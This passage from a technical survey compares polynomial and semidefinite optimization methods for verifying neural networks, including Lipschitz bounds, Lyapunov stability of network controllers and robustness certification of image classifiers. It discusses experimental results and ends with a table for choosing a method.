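A global Lipschitz constant is valid for all inputs, so it is computed only once, and certifying another image then takes a single run of the network. However, the formula uses the steepest slope everywhere, so it can underestimate the radius. With the constant 0.4, the margin in the running example has slope 0, $-1$ or 1, so $\Lambda = 1$. At $u = 0$ the formula gives the exact radius, 0.4. At $u = -1$ it gives 0.4 again, although the nearest tie is 1.4 away.

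The simplest upper bound on $\Lambda$ is the product of the norms of the weight matrices. In the example, this gives $\sqrt2 \cdot \sqrt5 \approx 3.16$, more than three times the true value.

### The derivative of ReLU as a polynomial constraint

To get better bounds, Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, describe the slope of each neuron by polynomials. Let $a$ be the derivative of $\mathrm{ReLU}$ at the pre-activation $v$. Then

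$$a(a - 1) = 0, \qquad \big(a - \tfrac12\big)v \ge 0.$$

As in the encoding of the sign function, the equation allows only two values, here 0 and 1. The inequality excludes the wrong one unless $v = 0$, when it allows both.

For perturbations in the maximum norm, $\Lambda$ is the largest possible sum of the absolute values of the partial derivatives. Introducing a variable $t_j$ with $t_j^2 \le 1$ for each input turns this sum into a polynomial. For a network with one hidden layer, weights $W$, and output weights $w_i$, the problem is to maximize

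$$\sum_{i,j} t_j\, W_{ij}\, a_i\, w_i$$

subject to the constraints on $t$, $a$ and the inputs. Every further hidden layer multiplies each term by another derivative, so $L$ hidden layers give an objective of degree $L + 1$.

An earlier method, LipOpt by Latorre and colleagues (2020), requires only $0 \le a \le 1$. In the running example the slope of the margin is $-a_1 + 2a_2$. This constraint allows $a_1 = 0$ and $a_2 = 1$, which gives the bound 2. The new inequalities require $u \le 0$ when $a_1 = 0$ and $u \ge \tfrac12$ when $a_2 = 1$, so they rule out this combination and the maximum is 1.

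Even the exact maximum of the new problem can exceed the Lipschitz constant. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(u) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$ computes $u$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. But the constraints allow both ReLU derivatives to equal 1 at $u = 0$, which gives a slope of 2. Chen and colleagues prove that the maximum is always a valid upper bound, which is sufficient for certification.

### A relaxation for nearly sparse problems

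At order two, this problem runs into the same obstacle as the margin problem, because the inequality for a neuron contains all the inputs.

Chen and colleagues use the fact that the problem is nearly sparse. If each pre-activation has its own variable, the constraints on a neuron's derivative involve only two variables, and only the affine equations connecting the pre-activations to the inputs involve many. Their relaxation, mentioned earlier, treats only these equations at order one.

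LipOpt instead solves a linear program. It combines products of constraints, up to degree three or four, using nonnegative numbers as coefficients. The table gives solving times and bounds on global Lipschitz constants for single random networks, where a larger $s$ means fewer zero weights. Random sampling gives a lower bound for comparison.

| Network | $s$ | SDP by Chen and colleagues | LipOpt, degree 3 | LipOpt, degree 4 | Sampling |
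|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 inputs, 80 neurons | 20 | 1.45 (3.1 s) | 1.55 (2.4 s) | 1.43 (128 s) | 1.05 |
| 80 inputs, 80 neurons | 80 | 2.68 (9.8 s) | 4.68 (71 s) | out of memory | 1.86 |
| 40 inputs, layers of 40 and 10 | 40 | 1.16 (166 s) | 1.68 (4.8 s) | 0.85 (28,034 s) | 0.48 |
| 40 inputs, layers of 40 and 10 | 80 | 2.05 (174 s) | 3.57 (6.3 s) | out of memory | 0.62 |

With one hidden layer and $s = 80$, the SDP was both tighter and faster than LipOpt at degree three. With two hidden layers, it was tighter but much slower. For the two-layer networks, Chen and colleagues used only order one and had to rewrite the cubic terms in the objective. Their bound at $s = 80$ is more than three times the sampled value, but this does not show how loose the bound is, because the sample may have missed the steepest slope.

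These networks are very small by current standards. In 2021 the same researchers extended the approach to equilibrium networks. The methods for large networks described earlier, such as SDP-CROWN, bound the margin over a given input set without using a Lipschitz constant.

### Stability of a system with a network controller

Suppose that a network $\psi$ steers a system whose state $x$ changes in discrete steps:

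$$x^+ = f(x, \psi(x)).$$

Here $f$ is a polynomial map and $x^+$ is the next state. The system is globally asymptotically stable if every starting state leads to the origin, and states that start close to the origin stay close. Korda (2022), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, proves this with a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that decreases at each step. Let $y$ contain the neuron values at $x$ and $y^+$ those at $x^+$. The function $V$ must satisfy

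$$V(x, y) \ge 0, \qquad V(x, y) - V(x^+, y^+) \ge \|x\|^2.$$

Adding up the second inequality along a trajectory $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$ shows that the sum of all $\|x_k\|^2$ is at most $V(x_0)$. The sum therefore converges, so its terms tend to zero and the state approaches the origin. For ReLU controllers and continuous $V$, the conditions also imply that states starting near the origin stay near it.

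Both inequalities must hold on the semialgebraic set defined by the ReLU constraints at $x$ and $x^+$ and the equation for $x^+$. Korda replaces the inequalities with SOS certificates of the usual form. The coefficients of $V$ are now unknown as well, but they enter the identities linearly, so the search for $V$ and the multipliers is still an SDP. Letting $V$ depend on the neuron values makes it more flexible. For example, with $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the polynomial $x^2 + y^2$ equals $x^2$ for negative states and $2x^2$ for positive ones.

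In the simplest case the state is a single number and

$$x^+ = \tfrac12 x - y, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x).$$

The choice $V = \tfrac43 x^2$ works, because

$$V(x) - V(x^+) - x^2 = -\tfrac43\, y(y - x).$$

The right side is a multiple of the ReLU equation, so it is zero for every state, and the system is stable.

A small change to the conditions also bounds how strongly the system amplifies disturbances. We let $V$ grow by up to $\gamma$ times the squared size of the disturbance, then minimize $\gamma$.

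### Limits of the search for a Lyapunov function

If the SDP has no solution, the system may still be stable, and a higher degree might succeed. But no algorithm can compute in advance which degree is enough. Korda proves that global asymptotic stability is undecidable even for linear systems with a ReLU controller. The proof uses the identity

$$\min(\max(x, -1), 1) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1) - 1,$$

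which lets such a system imitate any linear system whose state is clipped to $[-1, 1]$ after each step. Stability was already known to be undecidable for those. A robustness question, in contrast, always has a finite answer, because a ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces.

Restricting the states to a bounded set helps, because a polynomial Lyapunov function then exists whenever a twice differentiable one with quadratic bounds does. Even then, Putinar's theorem does not guarantee an SOS certificate, because it requires strict positivity and the decrease condition holds with equality at the origin.

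The missing slack also makes rounding errors harder to handle. $V$ still decreases if the residual is smaller than $\|x\|^2$. But a constant residual, however small, is larger than $\|x\|^2$ close to the origin, so the constant and linear terms must cancel exactly.

Korda tested random linear systems with a quadratic $V$ and identities of degree two. The table gives solving times for controllers with one hidden layer:

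| State variables | 10 neurons | 100 neurons | 200 neurons | 500 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 s | 1.20 s | 3.85 s | 59.04 s |
| 20 | 0.94 s | 10.95 s | 31.77 s | over the limit |
| 30 | 1.38 s | 15.41 s | 59.42 s | over the limit |
| 50 | 45.77 s | over the limit | over the limit | over the limit |

"Over the limit" means that setting up the SDP alone took more than two hours. With 10 state variables and 20 neurons per layer, a controller with 30 layers took 16.2 seconds.

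The SDP certified every stable system in the test, up to the solver's rounding error, and had no solution for the unstable ones. Korda notes that the theory does not explain this success. The test systems were special because all their controllers had zero biases. Doubling the state then doubles the next state, so a system that is stable near the origin is stable everywhere.

### Enumerating the regions of a Lyapunov function

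Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, use a ReLU network as the Lyapunov function itself. Training produces a candidate $V$, and the verifier lists all the regions on which $V$ is affine. In each region, $V$ is positive if it is positive at the corners. The gradient of $V$ is constant there, so the decrease condition for a system in continuous time, $\dot x = f(x)$, becomes

$$\nabla V \cdot f(x) < 0,$$

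and only $f$ is nonlinear. Branch and bound checks this inequality, and any violations serve as new training data.

The regions are those of $V$ rather than those of the controller. The experiments use tanh controllers, and the proof assumes that the system with its controller is continuously differentiable, which is generally not true with a ReLU controller. Korda's method, by contrast, describes ReLU controllers exactly but needs an approximation for tanh.

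To motivate the approach, Yarbrough and colleagues use the system

$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 + x_1 x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_2,$$

which is globally stable but has no global polynomial Lyapunov function. If $x_2$ starts large, $x_1$ first grows exponentially, and no polynomial can keep decreasing along all such trajectories. A logarithm can, since $\ln(1 + x_1^2) + x_2^2$ is a Lyapunov function for the whole plane. However, their experiments cover only bounded boxes, where this obstacle disappears. On the box $[-10, 10]^2$, a competing tool that searches for polynomial Lyapunov functions succeeded in 11.6 seconds. Hyperlyve took 8.3 seconds. On a box ten times as wide in $x_1$, the polynomial tool reached the one-hour limit and Hyperlyve took 19 seconds.

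For a pendulum with a small tanh controller, Hyperlyve needed 37 regions and 11 seconds. For a robot arm with four state variables and a controller with four layers of 64 neurons, it needed 3,010 regions and 53 minutes. Enumeration works best with few input variables. One ACAS Xu network, with five inputs and 300 ReLU units, had 39,835 regions on the tested domain, and Hyperlyve listed them in 8 seconds. A network with eight inputs and 512 units had 6.4 million regions, and listing them took almost 16 minutes.

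Yarbrough and colleagues call their verifier sound and complete. Completeness here applies to a given candidate $V$ and assumes that branch and bound can run without limit, so it doesn't contradict Korda's undecidability result. In practice, the verifier skips states within $10^{-6}$ of the origin in every coordinate, because floating-point arithmetic cannot confirm a strict decrease there. A successful run therefore shows that $V$ decreases everywhere else in the domain, but convergence to the origin needs a separate argument.

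## What the method has verified, and when to choose it

The most direct test of polynomial optimization as a verifier was on binary networks, where Yang and colleagues compared it with an exact solver on the same images. For ReLU networks, the evidence comes from semidefinite relaxations of the quadratic encoding, which are essentially order-one relaxations with extra constraints. The main competitor for these networks is bound propagation with branch and bound.

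### Binary networks against an exact solver

Yang and colleagues trained their two networks with 500 sign neurons per hidden layer on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Both classify over 95% of the test images correctly. Zeros make up 34% of the weights in the first network and 19% in the second.

The experiment tested three methods on the first 100 test images, using a 12-core desktop computer. The first two were the LP relaxation and the order-one SDP with redundant constraints, split into groups of variables. The third was Gurobi, a commercial solver, applied to an exact mixed-integer model. Gurobi had 600 seconds per image and only had to decide whether an attack exists.

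| Network and norm | Radius setting | LP: robust | SDP: robust | SDP: time | Gurobi: robust | Gurobi: refuted | Gurobi: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, maximum | 0.25 | 83 | 91 | 3.6 s | 95 | 3 | 0.04 s |
| | 0.50 | 31 | 60 | 6.7 s | 94 | 4 | 1.2 s |
| | 1.00 | 1 | 21 | 10.8 s | 50 | 15 | 252 s |
| | 1.50 | 0 | 6 | 38 s | 12 | 20 | 428 s |
| Second, maximum | 0.25 | 14 | 59 | 12 s | 95 | 3 | 2.2 s |
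| | 0.50 | 0 | 23 | 42 s | 63 | 9 | 221 s |
| | 0.75 | 0 | 9 | 139 s | 19 | 10 | 456 s |
| First, Euclidean | 10 | – | 70 | 5.2 s | 93 | 3 | 33 s |
| | 20 | – | 36 | 20 s | 30 | 4 | 447 s |
| | 30 | – | 13 | 34 s | 6 | 4 | 556 s |
| Second, Euclidean | 5 | – | 81 | 8.6 s | 96 | 2 | 3.3 s |
| | 10 | – | 46 | 19 s | 58 | 3 | 273 s |
| | 15 | – | 27 | 63 s | 23 | 4 | 476 s |

For the maximum norm, the setting is the maximum change allowed per pixel on the 0 to 255 scale. For the Euclidean norm, it is twice the maximum perturbation length on that scale, so a setting of 30 allows a length of up to 15. All times are averages per image.

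Gurobi is clearly better at small radii. At setting 0.25 it decided 98 of the 100 images on the first network almost instantly, while the SDP took 3.6 seconds per image and proved 91 robust. In the maximum norm, Gurobi proved more images robust than the SDP at every radius. It also refuted properties, which the SDP bounds cannot do.

The SDP does better than Gurobi when the perturbations are large, especially in the Euclidean norm. At setting 30, the SDP proved 13 images robust and Gurobi proved 6. Gurobi ran out of time on 8 of those 13, and it proved only one image robust that the SDP missed.

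Gurobi's running time grows much faster with the radius than the SDP's. On the 72nd image, for example, Gurobi took 1.4 seconds at a radius setting of 1.25 in the maximum norm and 15.7 seconds at 1.50, then timed out at 1.75. The SDP took 9.8, 28.5 and 37.8 seconds at the same three settings.

Yang and colleagues also measured how much the SDP improves on the LP by comparing both bounds with the smallest margin found among 10,000 random inputs. At the four maximum-norm radii for the first network, the SDP closed an average of 21%, 33%, 46% and 53% of the gap between the LP bound and that sampled margin. The true minimum cannot be higher than the sampled one, so the SDP closed at least as large a share of the true gap.

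Their largest network classifies the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and gets only 48% of the test images right. On 22 correctly classified images, with very small perturbations and a one-hour limit, the SDP proved four robust. Gurobi proved one of those four robust and showed that 12 others were not, each in under 90 seconds. Together, the two methods decided 16 of the 22 images.

### Where the speed-ups of 4.5 and 11.4 come from

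Yang and colleagues report that their method is on average 4.5 times faster than Gurobi in the maximum norm and 11.4 times faster in the Euclidean norm. They give no formula, but their tables reproduce both numbers. Take each network at its largest radius, keep only the images that the SDP proved robust, and divide Gurobi's total time by the SDP's:

$$
\frac{6 \cdot 191.95 + 9 \cdot 186.54}{6 \cdot 26.99 + 9 \cdot 52.01} \approx 4.5,
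\qquad
\frac{13 \cdot 467.16 + 27 \cdot 293.96}{13 \cdot 18.08 + 27 \cdot 36.73} \approx 11.4.
$$

Each product is a number of images times their average solving time in seconds. Counting a timed-out Gurobi run as 600 seconds understates the speed-up, but leaving out every image on which the SDP failed favours the SDP.

A few hard images also largely determine the first ratio. In the maximum norm, Gurobi was faster than the SDP on nine of the 15 images, finishing each within 17 seconds, but four of the other six account for 82% of Gurobi's total time. The SDP's advantage is more consistent in the Euclidean norm, where it was faster on 35 of the 40 images.

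For binary networks, it is therefore sensible to run the exact solver for about 20 seconds and use the SDP only if the solver fails. The exact solver can then continue on any image that the SDP leaves undecided.

### One SDP for all competing classes

With 100 classes, verifying one image normally takes 99 separate problems. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, combine them into one. They introduce a variable $\beta_k$ for every competing class $k$ and minimize

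$$F_c(x_0) - \sum_{k \ne c} \beta_k F_k(x_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{k \ne c} \beta_k = 1, \qquad \beta_k^2 = \beta_k.$$

The constraints make exactly one $\beta_k$ equal to 1 and the rest 0, so the minimum is the smallest margin over all competing classes. The objective now contains products of $\beta_k$ with neuron values, which give it degree two. The problem is therefore still a QCQP and has an order-one relaxation.

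Boyer and colleagues add products of valid inequalities to tighten this relaxation. They also eliminate neurons that are always active and replace the resulting products between non-adjacent layers with linear bounds. This keeps the groups of variables small but weakens the relaxation.

The method was tested on three fully connected ReLU networks, all trained to resist attacks, using a machine with 64 cores. Two classify MNIST digits and have nine layers of 100 or 200 neurons. The third classifies CIFAR-100 images into 100 classes. The method was compared with two earlier SDP methods that solve a separate problem for each class. Both exploit the network's layers, and one also adds products of inequalities.

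| Network | Radius | One SDP for all classes | SDP per class, with products | SDP per class, layers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 100, MNIST | 0.026 | 25 of 96 (98 min) | 41 of 96 (62 min) | 41 of 96 (9 min) |
| 9 × 200, MNIST | 0.015 | 71 of 100 (84 min) | 56 of 100 (203 min) | 56 of 100 (15 min) |
| CIFAR-100 network | 0.001 | 121 of 139 (35 min) | one image only (26 h) | one image only (20 h) |

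Each fraction is the share of correctly classified images that were certified, and the times are averages per image. With ten classes, the combined SDP was much slower than the simplest earlier method. On the smaller MNIST network, it also certified fewer images.

The combined problem is faster when there are many classes. With 99 competing classes, it took 35 minutes in total, while the layer-based method took 20 hours, or about 12 minutes per class. Boyer and colleagues state that the layer-based method's running time grows exponentially with the number of classes, but it should grow roughly in proportion to that number, because the method solves one problem per class.

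The certification rate on CIFAR-100 is high, but the network classified only 139 of the 1,000 chosen images correctly. The study compares its certification rates and times only with those of other SDP methods. It uses α,β-CROWN to bound the neurons but does not report how many images that verifier could certify by itself.

### Second-order cones, between LP and SDP

Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, replace the large positive semidefinite matrix with many small conditions. If $L$ is a pseudo-average, every pair of variables $a$ and $b$ must satisfy

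$$L(ab)^2 \le L(a^2)\,L(b^2).$$

This constraint requires a 2 by 2 block of the moment matrix to be positive semidefinite. It is also a second-order cone constraint, which solvers handle much faster than a large semidefinite one. Maleki and colleagues impose it only for selected pairs, at most 32 per hidden layer in their standard setting. They choose undecided neurons whose pre-activations have wide intervals and strongly influence the margin. Linear inequalities bound the selected products from above and below, and interval bounds cover the remaining terms in the ReLU equation.

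The small conditions are weaker than the full one. Suppose we minimize $ab + bc + ca$ with all three variables between $-1$ and 1. The true minimum is $-1$. The full moment matrix proves a lower bound of $-\tfrac32$, because

$$ab + bc + ca = \tfrac12(a + b + c)^2 - \tfrac12(a^2 + b^2 + c^2) \ge -\tfrac32.$$

The conditions on pairs allow all three products to have the pseudo-average $-1$, which gives only $-3$.

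The first experiment uses an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons and a radius of 0.1 in the maximum norm. The network's training included a penalty derived from an SDP bound, which favours SDP verification.

| Verifier | Certified images | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| LP | 12.31% | not reported |
| Second-order cones | 52.31% | 0.31 min |
| SDP | 86.15% | 329 min |
| LP, then cones, then SDP | 86.15% | 71 min |
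| The same, with a faster SDP stage | 86.15% | 45 min |

An attack failed on 90% of the images, so no sound method could certify more than that. The cone relaxation is about a thousand times faster than the SDP but fails to certify a third of the images in the test set. The last two rows show procedures that apply the methods in order to one competing class at a time. They use the SDP only for classes that the faster bounds cannot certify, and stop as soon as the SDP fails on one. These procedures certify as many images as the SDP alone in as little as a seventh of the time.

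Maleki and colleagues also compared the cone relaxation with α,β-CROWN on convolutional networks trained to make certification easy. The MNIST networks have 166,406 parameters and the CIFAR-10 networks 416,506. Where both methods finished, the cone relaxation certified at most eight more of 300 MNIST images and two more of 200 CIFAR-10 images. In one case it certified one fewer. Average times per image were similar on MNIST, at 43 and 40 seconds, but on CIFAR-10 the cone relaxation took about 305 seconds and α,β-CROWN about 120.

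These results depend on α,β-CROWN's limits of 120 seconds per property and 12 GB of graphics card memory. On two MNIST networks at a larger radius, α,β-CROWN ran out of memory, while the cone relaxation certified 7% to 8% of the images. With more time or memory, a complete verifier like α,β-CROWN can decide more cases, but a fixed relaxation cannot.

### Bound propagation on Euclidean balls

Bound propagation works well on boxes but can be very loose on Euclidean balls, because it encloses the ball in a box when it bounds the neurons. SDP-CROWN, the method of Chiu and colleagues, corrects this. They illustrate it with

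$$f(x) = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

on the unit disk. Over the enclosing square, the usual linear bound is $f \ge -\tfrac12 x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 - 1$. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes and raises the constant from $-1$ to $-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}$, which is valid on the disk. Minimizing the two linear functions over the disk gives about $-1.71$ and $-1.41$. The second value is the true minimum, $-\sqrt2$.

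An order-one certificate proves the same bound. With $y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$,

$$
\sqrt2 - y_1 - y_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\Big[(1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2) + \sum_{i=1}^2 \Big(\big(y_i - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big)^2 + (x_i - y_i)^2 - 2y_i(y_i - x_i)\Big)\Big].
$$

The constraint $1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2 \ge 0$ appears directly in the identity, so no box is needed. SDP-CROWN computes such bounds with a closed formula, which it can apply at every layer without solving an SDP.

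Chiu and colleagues tested 200 images per network. The table shows three of their nine networks. GCP-CROWN, one of the methods built into α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound and cutting planes.

| Network | Limit from attacks | SDP-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | Lipschitz product | Full SDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small, fully connected | 54% | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 41% (173 s) | 29% | 53% (0.3 h) |
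| MNIST, large, convolutional | 84% | 79.5% (88 s) | 0% (309 s) | 77% | too slow |
| CIFAR-10, large, convolutional | 72.5% | 63.5% (73 s) | 6% (286 s) | 47.5% | too slow |

On the small network, the full SDP came within one percentage point of the limit and clearly beat every other method. On the large networks, SDP-CROWN did best, well ahead of branch and bound. However, Chiu and colleagues retrained all the networks to have small Lipschitz constants, which is why even the simple product of norms certified 77% of the images in the second row. The results do not show how SDP-CROWN performs on networks trained without robustness in mind.

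### What the strongest general verifiers use

Ladner and colleagues reproduce descriptions of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition, and none mentions semidefinite programming or polynomial optimization. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation, branch and bound, and cutting planes, and uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks. Vibecheck, in second place, combines similar techniques. PyRAT, in third, propagates zonotopes (affine images of boxes) and also uses branch and bound.

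Even SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, beat four others. It runs an attack and then bound propagation, without any splitting.

The time limits alone would exclude most of the SDP methods above. The 3,618 instances have a combined limit of 147.5 hours, an average of about two and a half minutes each. Each classifier instance covers all competing classes. Boyer and colleagues needed between 35 and 98 minutes per image. Hardware explains part of the difference, since the eight best tools all used a graphics card, while the SDP experiments on binary and ReLU networks used ordinary processors.

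The competition still hasn't tested SDP methods in two cases. The first is inputs constrained to a Euclidean ball, the setting that suits these methods best. Every benchmark in the main track is available in an older file format that cannot express such a ball, but the new format allows nonlinear constraints, so a benchmark of this kind is possible. The second is networks with sign activations. The competition includes traffic-sign classifiers of this type with up to 1.7 million parameters, but nobody entered an SDP method for them.

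| Approach | Largest network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Order-one SDP for sign networks (Yang and colleagues) | 5,800 hidden neurons | 4 of 22 images certified |
| SDP split by layers, for ReLU (Boyer and colleagues) | nine layers of 200 neurons | 71 of 100 images certified |
| Second-order cones (Maleki and colleagues) | about 1.05 million parameters | 41% certified at radius 0.001 |
| SDP-CROWN (Chiu and colleagues) | 65,000 neurons, 2.47 million parameters | 63.5% certified |
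| Tools in the competition (Ladner and colleagues) | up to 138 million parameters | size of a benchmark network, not a certification rate |

The radii and the training differ, so the sizes in the table are not a ranking. The network with 138 million parameters is an image classifier, and the competition has 18 instances for it.

### The objection that semidefinite methods do not scale

Chiu and colleagues put the limit for SDP relaxations at about 10,000 neurons, even with the best solvers and hardware. The first-order method described earlier reached about 20,000, but with looser bounds. An interior-point solver can reach its limit on much smaller networks; one took 329 minutes per image for a single layer of 500 neurons.

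Tighter bounds mean fewer branches, so using an SDP inside branch and bound could still save time overall. Yang et al. and Boyer et al. both propose this, but neither tested it. Boyer et al. do cite a branch-and-bound method based on semidefinite relaxations, which Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio published in 2023.

On the first binary network at setting 1.00, one SDP took as long as about 360 linear programs (LPs), roughly the number of nodes in a full search tree with seven or eight levels of splits. An SDP therefore saves time only where it closes a branch that the LP would have to split at least that deeply. In practice the threshold is higher, because an LP solver can reuse the solution from the previous node, which is difficult for an interior-point SDP solver. SDPs are most promising on a few hard branches, after faster bounds have failed.

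The reply about Euclidean balls has much better support. Yang and colleagues tested it on sign networks, and Chiu and colleagues tested it on ReLU networks. In both studies, the semidefinite approach certified more images than branch and bound at large radii or on large networks.

Experiments also confirm that exploiting structure helps. Grouping variables made the binary networks tractable, combining the classes did the same for CIFAR-100, and trying faster relaxations first cut SDP verification time by 86%. Wide layers of undecided neurons are still difficult even with these techniques. SDP-CROWN can handle larger networks because it avoids the large matrix.

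### When someone else must check the proof

The competition cannot verify an answer that a property holds. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample, so a false proof remains undetected unless another tool finds a counterexample. This check may not be enough for a safety case, for example one that relies on Vibecheck, whose developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI coding assistant wrote it.

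An SOS certificate lets anyone check the result without trusting the solver. Branch and bound can also produce a checkable proof if it stores the linear bound for every final branch, but that proof grows with the search tree, whereas a certificate from a single relaxation has a fixed size.

The published SDP results are not yet proofs in this strict sense, because Yang and colleagues report the solver's bounds without correcting for rounding errors. The certified results would probably survive the correction, since the smallest certified margin in their detailed tables is 0.14, well above the 0.016 loss estimated earlier for the undivided relaxation.

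### Choosing a method

The recommendations below apply after an attack has failed to find a counterexample. They follow experimental results where available, but the size limits are rough and depend mainly on the number of undecided neurons.

| Activation | Input set | Network size | First choice | If it fails | If someone must check the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Box | Up to several hundred undecided neurons | Bound propagation with branch and bound | Second-order cones, then an SDP for the remaining classes | Order-one certificate with an exact residual |
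| ReLU | Box | Larger | Bound propagation with branch and bound | More time, or a smaller radius | Stored linear bounds for every branch |
| ReLU | Euclidean ball | Small and fully connected | SDP-CROWN | Full SDP | Order-one certificate with an exact residual |
| ReLU | Euclidean ball | Up to about 65,000 neurons | SDP-CROWN | Retrain for a smaller Lipschitz constant | Recheck the linear bounds with outward rounding |
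| Sign | Box | About 1,000 hidden neurons | Mixed-integer solver with a short time limit | Order-one SDP with redundant constraints | SDP certificate with an exact residual |
| Sign | Euclidean ball | About 1,000 hidden neurons | Mixed-integer solver at small radii, order-one SDP at large ones | The other of the two | SDP certificate with an exact residual |
| Sigmoid or tanh | Box | Any | Bound propagation with branch and bound | Sparse SOS with sector constraints, for layers of a few dozen neurons | SOS certificate, plus a proof of the sector constraints |
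| Polynomial | Euclidean ball | About ten inputs | SOS bound on the distance to the boundary | Higher order, or a list of all critical points | SOS certificate |
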